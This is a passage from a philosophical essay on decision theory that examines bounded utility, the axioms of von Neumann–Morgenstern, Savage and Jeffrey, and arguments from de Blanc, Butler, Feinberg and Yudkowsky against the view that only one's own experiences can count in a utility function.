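With a bounded utility function, every plan has a finite average, however many futures it might lead to, and the error bound applies. Savage leaned towards a cap in 1954 but decided not to assume one, mainly because a cap would have been mathematically awkward. Statisticians, for example, often use penalties that grow without limit, with the square of an error. Savage later discovered with Peter Fishburn, to his surprise, that his axioms already implied bounded utility. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that the first six axioms cover only acts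 with finitely many consequences, and the seventh extends the theory to the rest. According to *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Kenneth Arrow's version of the theory also implies bounded utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not settle the matter. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem doesn't prove that an agent must maximize expected utility when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes.

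*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by Robert Aumann for capping utility that uses only finite lotteries. Suppose a long and happy life is worth 100 and an early death 0. If utilities have no upper limit, some prize is worth more than 100 million, and the agent should give up the long life for a one-in-a-million chance of that prize and an early death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles *fanaticism*. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* surveys the arguments for and against it and includes bounded utilities among the alternatives.

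A cap also has strange results. The man gave one stranger's life a score of 20, and if he gave every further life 20 as well, his utilities would have no limit. Suppose he instead scores n lives at 20,000n / (n + 1,000), which stays below 20,000. One life is still worth about 20 and ten lives about 198, so his ordinary choices would hardly change. But a million lives score 19,980.02, and a 99.9 percent chance of saving a trillion scores just under 19,980, so he would rather save a million people for certain. Raising the cap would only move this problem to larger numbers.

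Some critics of caps would restrict the lotteries instead. Even with unlimited utilities, the average exists if large prizes are unlikely enough. For example, if the prize of 2^k has probability 2 × 3^-k, the average is 4. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unlimited utilities together with well-behaved infinite games like this one. But it is hard to justify excluding the badly behaved games, and an agent that meets de Blanc's assumptions cannot exclude them.

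An agent who does allow unlimited utilities can foreseeably lose through her own choices. Suppose a woman owns one play of the St. Petersburg game and looks at her result. Any result is finite, and a fresh play has infinite expected utility, so she would give up 10 units to swap. She knows in advance that she will end up with an unseen play minus 10, when she could have kept the unseen play she already had. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* proves a theorem about this kind of conflict. Preferences that allow unlimited utilities and rank every possible lottery must violate a dominance principle, which says roughly that replacing each result of a lottery with a better one improves the lottery.

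In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found a related problem. Let Z be the payoff of a St. Petersburg game, and suppose someone also flips a separate fair coin. Ticket X pays 2 if the coin lands heads and 2Z if it lands tails, and ticket Y does the reverse. Each ticket has the same chances of the same payoffs as Z, so it seems an agent should be indifferent between X, Y and Z. But X and Y together always pay 2 + 2Z, which is 2 more than two copies of Z. An indifferent agent would therefore trade X and Y for two copies of Z and lose 2 for certain.

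*Trust in Bayes* sets out a similar argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which an agent with unlimited utilities accepts an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Some philosophers deny that losing such a series shows any irrationality. The extra-coin argument is harder to dismiss because it involves only one trade. For most purposes, a cap on utility seems the less bad option, since it leads to strange answers only when the stakes are enormous.

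Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, suggests relying less on averages. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some level. A St. Petersburg game with 1 added to every prize dominates the original, although both averages are infinite. Stochastic dominance alone leaves many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney shows that it ranks far more of them when the agent is already very uncertain about how much value the world contains. It then matches most of the plausible rankings given by expected value, without requiring fanaticism. He thinks this uncertainty is unavoidable for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. An agent who counts only her own experiences may have much less of it, so stochastic dominance may leave more of her options unranked.

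## What the theorems of decision theory require of the inputs

Someone who thinks only experiences can count needs a limit on what utilities may depend on, which a cap on their size does not provide. The best-known theorems that justify averaging utilities, which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, from Savage, and from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, do not contain such a limit either.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

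Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 is about an agent who ranks lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
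- *Independence*: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with a third lottery C.

Each of these axioms has its critics. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, a preference that would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. It also questions completeness, doubting that a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Completeness is harder to satisfy when the futures differ in many ways, but an agent who counted only her own life would also have trouble, since parts of one person's welfare can be hard to weigh against each other.

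We have already seen how to measure a utility with a gamble. Continuity guarantees that a suitable gamble exists, and independence explains why an agent can average the results. In the encyclopedia's example, a tourist prefers Cardiff (utility 1) to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam (utility 0). She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

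Now she is offered a ticket with a 0.6 chance of Bangkok and a 0.4 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the equally good gamble makes the ticket no better or worse. The ticket then gives her a 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam. This chance of Cardiff equals the ticket's expected utility. Every ticket reduces to a single chance of Cardiff in this way, and she prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, so she ranks tickets by expected utility. She would therefore prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which is worth 0.5, to this ticket.

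The argument used no facts about the three cities, so it would work equally well if the prizes were three fates for a stranger. The theorem also holds in reverse. Suppose an agent assigns any numbers to a finite list of futures and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Her ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. It is continuous because a weighted average of two numbers takes every value between them as the weights change. It satisfies independence because mixing C into both lotteries adds the same amount to each side of the comparison. So de Blanc is right, in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, that an agent can base utilities on any properties of the futures and still satisfy the axioms.

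### Indifference within matched pairs

An experience-only utility function also requires the agent to be indifferent between the two futures in every matched pair, as we have already seen. Conversely, if she is indifferent within every matched pair, her utility function has the form U(f) = V(e(f)). For each course of experience x, let V(x) be the utility of any future that contains x. The choice of future doesn't matter, because all futures that contain x have the same utility.

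In two of the futures, the woman posts medicine to the stranger, who lives in one and dies in the other. An experience-only agent would be indifferent between them. Savage suggests that if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a small bonus to one should be enough to make the agent choose it, though he admits that this assumes we already know what counts as a small bonus. The experience-only agent would therefore prefer the future in which the stranger dies if it also contained a slightly better cup of tea.

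None of the four axioms implies that only an agent's own experiences can count. The woman's world-based function gives 9 to the future in which he lives and −1 to the one in which he dies, so she is not indifferent between them. Ranking lotteries by the average of these numbers satisfies all four axioms, as it would with any other numbers. The axioms also allow an experience-only function, since an agent who maximizes pleasure minus pain satisfies them too.

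However, the list of outcomes can impose the extra condition without anyone noticing. If the list contains only courses of experience, no two outcomes on it can involve the same experiences and differ in something else, so every utility function on the list is automatically experience-only.

Reading "utility" as pleasure has the same effect. As Thoma points out, it would then seem that true altruism is never rational.

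### Savage's "states of the person"

Savage does not limit consequences to a person's own experiences. His examples include money, life, health, the approval of friends, the "well-being of others" and "the will of God", and he ends the list with "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". Without these examples, he could seem to support the experience-only view, because he defines a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person" and says that consequences might be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world".

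The example he uses to introduce the idea shows the same thing. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
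| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The two consequences in the bottom row differ only in whether the discarded egg was good. If the man throws the egg away without inspecting it, he never finds out, and he eats the same omelet either way. Savage still lists the two as different consequences, and he introduces the table as showing consequences of concern to the man.

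Savage separated states from consequences because he wanted to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. This reason has nothing to do with experience. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, she presumably thinks rain more likely. But that inference fails, as it did with Jones's convertible, if the prize is worth more in some states than in others. So Savage attaches probabilities only to states and utilities only to consequences, and he assumes that a consequence is equally good in every state.

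A state has to be a description of the world so complete that anyone who knew it was true would know the consequences of every action. This is Kenneth Arrow's definition, which Schipper quotes in *A Note on States and Acts*. Joyce's rule about thin descriptions requires consequences to be detailed too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the consequence has to include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather".

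The same reasoning applies to the stranger. If the woman cares whether he lives, the consequence "I spend a tedious afternoon" is better in some states than in others, so she has to split it into "I spend a tedious afternoon and he lives" and "I spend a tedious afternoon and he dies". The consequences have to include whatever she cares about, even if it happens on another continent. A "state of the person" in Savage's sense can therefore include the stranger's survival.

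The framework requires the agent to rank every way of assigning consequences to states, which Broome calls the Rectangular Field Assumption. This is awkward because some of these assignments are acts that nobody could perform. One assigns the consequence "lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. Another saves the stranger in a state where his illness kills him whatever anyone does.

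Experiences cause slightly less trouble here, because a thorough enough deception could give someone the experience of a hot day when it is cold, even though it could not make the day hot. But even an agent who counts only experiences would have to rank an act that gives her forty more years of contentment in a state where she dies tonight. The difficulty is a reason to look for a better framework, and restricting the inputs to experiences would not remove it.

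### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops Savage's division. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, meaning descriptions that can be true or false. The agent gives each a probability and a *desirability*. A proposition's desirability is an average over the different ways it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

The woman's "I post the medicine" can be true in two ways, and averaging over them gives it a desirability of 7, the same as its expected utility. "The stranger lives" and "I will believe that the stranger lives" also have desirabilities, which can differ from each other.

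In this framework, an agent counts only her own experiences if adding any compatible fact to a complete description of them leaves the description's desirability unchanged. Jeffrey's axioms don't require this. The most distinctive one, *averaging*, requires that if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" is no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse. Her ranking of "he lives or he dies" can satisfy this whether or not she cares which happens. Another axiom, *impartiality*, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it", makes it possible to tell from an agent's preferences whether she finds two propositions equally probable.

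The agent no longer has to rank impossible acts, since she ranks only propositions that she thinks might be true. But we can infer less about her from her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bolker's theorem for this framework allows the same preferences to fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. This can happen only if her desirabilities are bounded, so capping utility has a drawback here that it didn't have before. Joyce removes the ambiguity by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely.

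Jeffrey's framework also doesn't require complete futures. An agent can value "my daughter is well" directly, without assigning a number to every detailed history of the universe in which her daughter is well. If utilities belonged only to complete physical descriptions, she would need a way to identify her daughter in a list of particles, and she might have to rebuild her utility function whenever physical theories changed. But a utility function can take ordinary things such as people as its inputs, so that particles appear only in the agent's predictions. Jeffrey's framework also doesn't explain how her desirabilities should change when she acquires new concepts.

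Another argument for avoiding complete futures is that they can have features nobody could ever finish checking. Suppose a future is worth 10 if someone presses a certain button on some day, and −10 if nobody ever does. A program that searches an endless future for the first press will never stop if there isn't one. But an agent who needs only desirabilities can calculate them from probabilities, without searching the whole future. Say she gives probability 1/2 to the button never being pressed, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to the first press coming on day one, two, three and so on. Her expected utility starts at 0. After two days without a press, the probability that nobody will ever press it has risen to 0.8, and her expected utility has fallen to −6.

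This doesn't always work. Suppose she believes that someone will press the button on day n if a randomly chosen computer program stops after exactly n steps. No program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy the probability that the button is ever pressed, so the desirability is as hard to calculate as the utilities were. It is also debatable whether an agent needs preferences of this kind. Restricting the inputs to experiences wouldn't avoid the problem, because an agent who lives forever might care whether she will ever again be in pain.

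### What free choice of inputs costs

If any feature of a future can be an input to the utility function, an agent can do almost anything and still maximize expected utility. Readers of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* argued about this using the example of a traveller who prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California, and California to Alaska. Giving each place a single number can't represent these preferences, because Alaska's number would have to be higher than itself.

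One commenter replied that the traveller's utilities could depend on where he is now. He could assign a utility of 1 to Alaska when he is in Boston, to California when he is in Alaska, and to Boston when he is in California, and 0 to staying put. He would then drive in circles forever, maximizing utility on every leg.

A critic objected that this avoids the problem, and described a traveller who is in Alaska throughout. He would rather stay than go to Boston, and would rather go to California than stay. But if he must leave for one of the other two, he chooses Boston. His starting point is always the same, so it can't explain the cycle in his preferences. A reply made the list of options an input as well, so that California gets a utility of 1 when the alternative is Alaska, but Boston gets 1 when the alternative is California. As an extreme case, another commenter gave a utility function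 that fits any behaviour, because it assigns 1 to whatever action one's decision procedure selects and 0 to anything else.

Such repairs also undermine the usual argument for transitivity. Suppose the traveller pays $10 on one leg of each lap. After every lap he is back where he started with $10 less, which is supposed to show that his preferences are irrational. But if "Alaska after a trip through California and Boston" is a different outcome from "Alaska", he has paid $10 for a tour. That description is fair if he enjoys driving, but otherwise it is only an excuse for his intransitive preferences.

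The repairs don't help anyone predict his behaviour either. As one commenter observed, if a man picks Spain over Greece, Greece over Turkey and Turkey over Spain, we can't tell what he would do if offered all three. A utility function that treats every list of options separately doesn't help us predict that choice.

Redescribing the outcomes can be reasonable, though. Maurice Allais found the standard case in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn:

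| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. These preferences violate independence, because the two choices differ only in the last column, where the two options within each choice pay the same amount. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), while preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

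Suppose that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. Let $2,500 be worth 100 and $2,400 be worth 96. L3 then beats L4, by 33 to 32.64. If regret lowers the value of winning nothing in L1 by more than 36, L2 also beats L1, and the conflict disappears. This is formally the same move that was used to defend the traveller's preferences, though here it looks like a plausible account of what people care about.

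Allowing only experiences as inputs wouldn't make the theory stricter in these cases. The regret is an experience, and so is whatever the traveller feels when he arrives in Alaska having turned down Boston. We can give that feeling any utility. If the experiences in two futures differ even slightly, an experience-only function can rank the futures either way, so the traveller's preferences can still go in a circle. The function cannot fit a preference between futures, or between lotteries, that offer exactly the same experiences, so the restriction does rule out caring about a stranger for his own sake.

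### Broome's limit on what counts as different

Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) by limiting which outcomes we may treat as different. Thoma reports his rule as saying that we may distinguish two outcomes in a decision problem only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like and require indifference wherever a preference between them would be irrational.

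If the traveller gets nothing out of driving, it is irrational for him to prefer visiting Alaska when he could have chosen Boston over visiting Alaska when he could have chosen California. The two then count as one outcome, and his preferences really are circular. But it seems reasonable to prefer disappointment alone to disappointment plus regret, so these can count as different outcomes, and the Allais preferences can be consistent with expected utility theory.

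Broome uses the rule against a view descended from David Hume, on which a person's preferences can be irrational only by being incoherent. He argues that unless we limit how finely we divide outcomes, any preferences count as coherent, so the view implies that any preferences are rational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humean view, arguing that standard decision theory assumes a description of the problem that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and so can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate.

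Transitivity constrains preferences once we have settled on a list of outcomes. But if we can wait to settle the list until we have seen someone's choices, no choices will ever violate transitivity. Broome is right that we need a further principle, but his is more demanding than this problem requires. To apply it, we have to know which preferences are irrational in themselves, and a Humean denies that any are.

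Other philosophers have proposed rules that rely on facts about the agent. Philip Pettit would distinguish two outcomes only when they differ in a quality the agent cares about, where caring involves more than having preferences between outcomes. What the traveller says about whether he likes driving could then count as evidence, and so could how he spends his weekends. James Dreier would distinguish two outcomes when the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. His rule is less help with the traveller, because "Alaska when Boston was available" and "Alaska when California was available" specify different sets of options, and it is hard to see how anyone could offer him a choice between them.

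A modest version of Pettit's idea would be enough for most purposes. We would use evidence from outside the choice in question to decide what the agent cares about, and then use the same inputs for all her choices. "The stranger lives" passes this test. It can affect whether the woman posts medicine, gives blood or drives carefully, and if it never made any difference we would have reason to drop it. "Acting as my procedure dictates" fails, because we can't predict anything from it until we know what she will do.

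On Pettit's rule, the future in which the stranger lives is different from the one in which he dies if the woman cares about his survival. On Dreier's, the two are different if she prefers that he lives. Broome's rule also lets her distinguish them, unless that preference is irrational. To argue from Broome's rule for experience-only functions, someone would have to show that every such preference is irrational, and the axioms don't help show this.

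## The argument that only your own experiences can count, and where it fails

The axioms allow an agent to care about a stranger's survival for its own sake. Someone who thinks this is impossible needs an argument that doesn't rest on the axioms alone. The one de Blanc attacked starts from the fact that only an agent's state of mind can drive her decisions.

### From the present mind to future minds

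De Blanc sketches the argument in a few lines of *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. Your state of mind *screens off* the outside world from your decision. In other words, if we already know your complete state of mind as you decide, further facts about the world tell us nothing more about what you will choose.
2. So your utility function takes a state of mind as its input, and not a state of the world.
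3. So when you choose between plans, you can compare only the experiences you expect to have, and not anything else the plans would bring about.

Step 1 is true, or nearly true. Suppose the woman with the medicine thinks her parcel has a 0.8 chance of arriving, but postal workers in the stranger's country went on strike this morning. She hasn't heard, so she posts it. If she had read about the strike, she might have kept the parcel, but then her state of mind would have been different too. Once we know what she believes about the post, knowing its real state doesn't help us predict her decision.

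The mistake is in the move to step 2, where "a state of mind" can mean two things. The woman's present state of mind is the one that screens off the world, but the experiences in step 3 belong to future states of mind, which she has to predict.

If step 2 means that utility depends only on her present state of mind, then all the futures she is comparing have the same utility, because they branch off from the same moment and her state of mind at that moment is the same in each. This is absurd, because it would leave her no reason to prefer any plan to any other.

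If step 2 is about her future states of mind, it doesn't follow from step 1. Her future pleasure and the stranger's survival both come after her decision, so only her present predictions of them can influence it. If screening off ruled out the stranger's survival as an input, it would rule out her own future pleasure as well.

Let m be the woman's present state of mind. Step 1 implies that her decision depends only on m. Since m includes her preferences, it determines her utility function, U_m. Step 3 follows only if U_m is also experience-only, which step 1 doesn't guarantee. Her world-based function adds 10 to any future in which the stranger lives. That 10 and her prediction about the stranger are both part of m, but the prediction is about someone outside her mind.

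De Blanc makes the same diagnosis from his diagrams, where the argument confuses the big box, the mind now calculating, with the tiny boxes, the minds it extrapolates. (A related argument starts from the fact that an agent has access only to its sense data. The next section deals with it.)

### What de Blanc's reply proves

Some readers thought the reply proved nothing. One wrote that if the experience-only view is correct, the rest of the future is not a valid input, so using it as an input in a diagram assumes that the view is wrong. Another called the post a non sequitur, since it seemed to argue that the input need not be a state of mind because a state of the universe is more general than a state of mind. A third answered that de Blanc was attacking a specific argument, and that although we can only evaluate things using our minds, it doesn't follow that we can care only about states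 of our minds.

The third reader is right that refuting an argument doesn't refute its conclusion, and nothing in the post requires an agent whose utility is pleasure minus pain to change. But the post attacks the view that no agent *can* have any other kind of utility function. A single consistent counterexample refutes that view, and the woman's utility function is one because it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

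So the inputs to a utility function need not be experiences, though perhaps they should be. De Blanc ends by telling his readers that they are free to care about family, friends and "fluffy animals". He has shown that they are free to do so, but not that they should.

In *Psychological Egoism*, Joel Feinberg (1978) had found nearly the same mistake in the argument that because all my actions come from my own motives, I am always pursuing something for myself. The premise is a tautology, so no factual claim about what I pursue can follow from it. An act is selfish because of what its motive aims at, whoever the motive belongs to. If having a motive of one's own were enough to make an act selfish, an unselfish act would have to be one that the agent had no motive for.

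Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, describes this as a difference between the *subject* of a desire, the person who has it, and its *object*, what it aims at. De Blanc's big box belongs to the subject, while the object can be anywhere.

Some philosophers define self-interest as getting what one wants, which could reintroduce the mistake. A father who dies to save his child would then be acting in his own interest by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such accounts as most plausible when they count only desires that concern oneself.

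### The soldier and the grenade

Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the others in his trench. De Blanc imagines a defender of the experience-only view explaining that the soldier must expect enough satisfaction in the moments before death to outweigh the rest of his life.

Suppose the grenade explodes after three seconds, and he would otherwise have lived another forty years, pleasant on the whole. Forty years is about 1.26 billion seconds, so to make up for them, his last three seconds would have to be, on average, about 420 million times as pleasant as an ordinary second, even after subtracting the terror. De Blanc thinks this is psychologically unrealistic, which seems right. The soldier might wrongly expect such bliss, but that would need explaining, since he has never felt anything like it. Feinberg gives the example of Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who soaked themselves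 in gasoline, set themselves alight and threw themselves on German tanks. He finds it incredible that their real aim was a pleasant sensation.

One of de Blanc's readers suggested guilt as the explanation instead. A man who could have saved his friends and didn't might suffer for the rest of his life. If the soldier expects forty years so miserable that they would be worse than no life at all, an experience-only function could favour falling on the grenade. This explanation at least involves a harm large enough to outweigh losing his life, and it may be true of some soldiers. But a man who cared only about his own experiences would look for a way to avoid guilt without dying. The same reader thought a rational survivor could probably overcome the guilt.

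In *Fake Selfishness* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, suggests asking people who claim to be purely selfish whether they would die immediately to save the Earth, or live in comfort for one more year and then die along with everyone else. Anyone who chose the extra year could feel guilty only for that year, so avoiding guilt is a weak explanation for choosing to die immediately.

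Yudkowsky once met a man who said he was purely selfish and urged Yudkowsky to be selfish too. Yudkowsky asked why a selfish man would want that, when he could encourage other people to be altruistic and exploit them. The man replied that selfish people realize they benefit more from being productive than from passing laws that infringe on his property. But Yudkowsky already opposed such laws, and as an altruist he had chosen a job that he expected to benefit many people, including this man, over one that paid more. He then asked whether the man had looked for the most selfish thing he could do and concluded that it was urging others to be selfish, or had wanted to convert people and looked for a selfish reason afterwards. The man admitted that the second might be true.

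One conversation proves little about human motives, but it shows how easily someone can find a selfish reason for an act after choosing it. If we could supply such a reason for any act, then being able to supply one for the soldier's act is no evidence that he acted for that reason.

### Pleasant thoughts and thoughts of pleasure

A reader who offered a "mild defense" of the experience-only view dropped the appeal to bliss before death. In this reader's version, the soldier says he would die for others because it pleases him *now* to think of himself as someone who would. If the day comes, he will jump because losing this picture of himself would seem worse, in that moment, than dying.

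This is more believable, because no future pleasure has to outweigh forty years, but it gives up the view that only your own experiences can count. Let T(f) be how pleasant the soldier finds the thought of future f at the moment he decides, and suppose he uses T as his utility function. Consider two futures in which he dies on the grenade. His friends survive the war in the first, and a shell kills them all an hour later in the second. His own experiences are the same in both, so the futures are a matched pair. But he finds the thought of the first much more pleasant, so T gives them different utilities and is therefore a world-based function.

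The defence seemed to work because it is easy to confuse a pleasant thought with a thought of pleasure. The thought of his friends as old men, forty years after his own death, is pleasant, but it isn't a thought of any pleasure he will have. A thought of one's own pleasure can also be unpleasant. A man who has given up drinking, for example, may be frightened by the thought of how much he would enjoy a whisky.

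A defender might insist that the soldier jumps *in order to* enjoy the thought, or to avoid a painful one. If so, his reward is three seconds of an intact self-image, and the calculation comes out as badly as before. Saying that only the present moment counts for him would help, but then it becomes hard to explain why anyone makes a dental appointment for next month. The defender could reply that the thought of healthy teeth pleases people now, but this is T again, applied to teeth instead of friends.

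Brains may rank futures by how it feels to imagine them. The feeling would then be only their way of measuring a future, and it could respond to features of that future other than your own experiences.

### Whether satisfaction needs another desire

If the soldier had time to feel satisfied, it would presumably be because his friends were safe. Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that such pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. He used "self-love" for a person's general desire for his own happiness. Hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a friend aim instead at particular things outside us. Getting those things pleases us only because we already had an appetite for them. Without one, Butler said, we would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone. He concluded that a person whose only desire was self-love could not be happy.

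Butler also answered the argument that a man's love for his friend is self-love because the love, and the pleasure of satisfying it, are his own. He replied that by this definition no creature can act from anything but self-love, and we would need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates his advantage from someone who rushes to certain ruin to save a friend or harm an enemy. Feinberg adds that people have perhaps sacrificed themselves out of hatred as often as out of kindness, so denying that everyone is selfish does not imply that people are good.

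Butler also says in the same sermon that love of one's neighbour, considered as a virtue, is satisfied by the awareness of trying to do good, but as a natural affection it is satisfied only by the "actual accomplishment". The woman has the awareness as soon as she posts the medicine. The accomplishment is the stranger's survival, which she will never hear about.

Butler did not oppose self-interest. He allowed that when we "sit down in a cool hour" we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least won't work against our happiness. But this is a condition on what we can justify, and people may want things that don't meet it.

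Feinberg applies Butler's reasoning to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which may be apocryphal. Lincoln was telling a fellow coach passenger that selfishness lies behind all good deeds when they passed a sow crying out because her piglets were about to drown. He had the driver stop, ran back and lifted the piglets out of the mud. He then claimed he had done it for himself, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg replies that if Lincoln cared nothing about the pigs, it is hard to explain why saving them would give him peace of mind. The pleasure was a result of the act, and a result need not be the purpose. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

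Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. If he gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes ibuprofen, he will feel less pain. He wants that, but his main reason may be that he wants to finish the post. To reduce everything we value to happiness, we would have to show that happiness is the only result that matters in our decisions. It isn't enough to show that happiness is involved in all of them, or even that it is the most important result.

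However, Butler's argument has a gap, because the fact that a desire came before the pleasure doesn't show that we wanted the thing for its own sake. A hedonist can agree that we want food before we enjoy it, but say that we want it only because we expect to enjoy it. Similarly, Lincoln may have rescued the squealing pigs only to get some peace, because the noise upset him as a dripping tap upsets other people. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who named the argument "Butler's stone", challenged it, and Tilley (2018) examines and rejects two possible defences.

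Tilley thinks the stone is still useful because it blocks a popular argument that we desire only pleasure for its own sake. That seems right, because even if getting what we want pleases us, it doesn't follow that the pleasure was what we wanted.

Feinberg tries for a stronger result by separating two senses of "pleasure". It can mean a pleasant sensation, such as the feel of a hot bath. The claim that people want only pleasure is then empirical but false, since people also take baths to get clean. "Pleasure" can also mean satisfaction at getting what one wants. In that sense, Feinberg argues, the claim can't be completed, because if people want only the satisfaction of their desires, those desires must themselves be for satisfaction, and so on without end.

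The regress works if every satisfaction needs an earlier desire. But a hedonist can stop it by combining the two senses of pleasure, so that people want both pleasant sensations and feelings such as relief, which might come from upbringing without any prior wish. Feinberg also describes a man called Jones who wants only to be happy and can't be. Jones has no interest in science, art, sport, conversation or other people's misery. But Feinberg also stipulates that Jones dislikes swimming and gets only sunburn from the sun. If Jones enjoyed a physical pleasure such as hot baths, he might be quite happy.

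So the hedonist's position is at least coherent. People may also always be deceiving themselves when they think their motives are unselfish. Feinberg calls the argument from self-deception inconclusive but not fallacious, because people do often deceive themselves. He thought the claim that they always do needed far more evidence than anyone had. Psychologists have since run experiments on altruism to test it.

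Yudkowsky's essay also gives an example that doesn't depend on whether desire or pleasure comes first. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky surprised Stock by saying he would make sure never to take them, because he wants the discovery as well as the joy. Yet he wouldn't value a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. Everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences somewhere.

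For Yudkowsky, discovery and joy are complements, meaning that each is worth more with the other. He might score a real discovery that he enjoys at 10, the joy alone at 2, and a discovery that brings no joy at 1. If a pill gave him the joy and also made him believe he had made the discovery, his experience would be exactly the same as in the real case, but he would still score the future with the pill at 2 and the real one at 10. His utility function is therefore world-based, although a future without experiences might be worth nothing to him. Someone can think that nothing matters unless somebody experiences it and still think that experiences aren't all that matters.

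### Whether pleasure forms all our desires

A hedonist can also admit that we want things other than pleasure for their own sake, but claim that pleasure made us want them. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) uses this idea to defend hedonism about well-being against Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. Most people say they would refuse to connect to it.

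Silverstein takes his psychology from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. We come to want an activity more when it makes us happy and less when it makes us unhappy. After enough happy repetition, we want the activity for itself. Silverstein might take up philosophy for the pleasure it gives him and end up wanting to do it even if the pleasure stopped, though years of misery would eventually end that desire. Brandt thinks all desires begin this way, but Silverstein needs only the weaker claim that pleasure plays a large part in forming them.

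He combines this with an observation from Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, that people who aim only at happiness tend to miss it. Experience therefore weakens that aim and strengthens our desires for things like friendship and autonomy. We also learn from experience that deception usually ends in suffering, so we come to want contact with reality for its own sake. We keep that desire even when we imagine a machine in which deception would be blissful.

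According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, this argument depends on psychological hedonism, and people's refusal to connect to the machine looks like a counterexample to it. But Silverstein grants that we care about more than our experiences. He cites Brandt's remark that past happiness can determine what we want now, even when what we want is something else, such as knowledge or our children's welfare. The encyclopedia also considers a weaker version plausible, in which people refuse partly to avoid immediate distress, as some people avoid the dentist. We would need experiments to find out how much of the refusal this explains.

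The cause of a desire is often different from its object. A woman may love the sea because she was happy when her father took her there as a child. She now wants the sea, and an evening inland with her father would not satisfy that desire.

If Silverstein's theory is true, it therefore explains how pleasure can give someone a world-based utility function. It also explains the soldier's action much better than the idea that he expects bliss before death. Years of friendship made him happy and left him wanting his friends to live. When the grenade lands, he acts on that desire, though doing so will bring him no happiness and he doesn't need to expect any.

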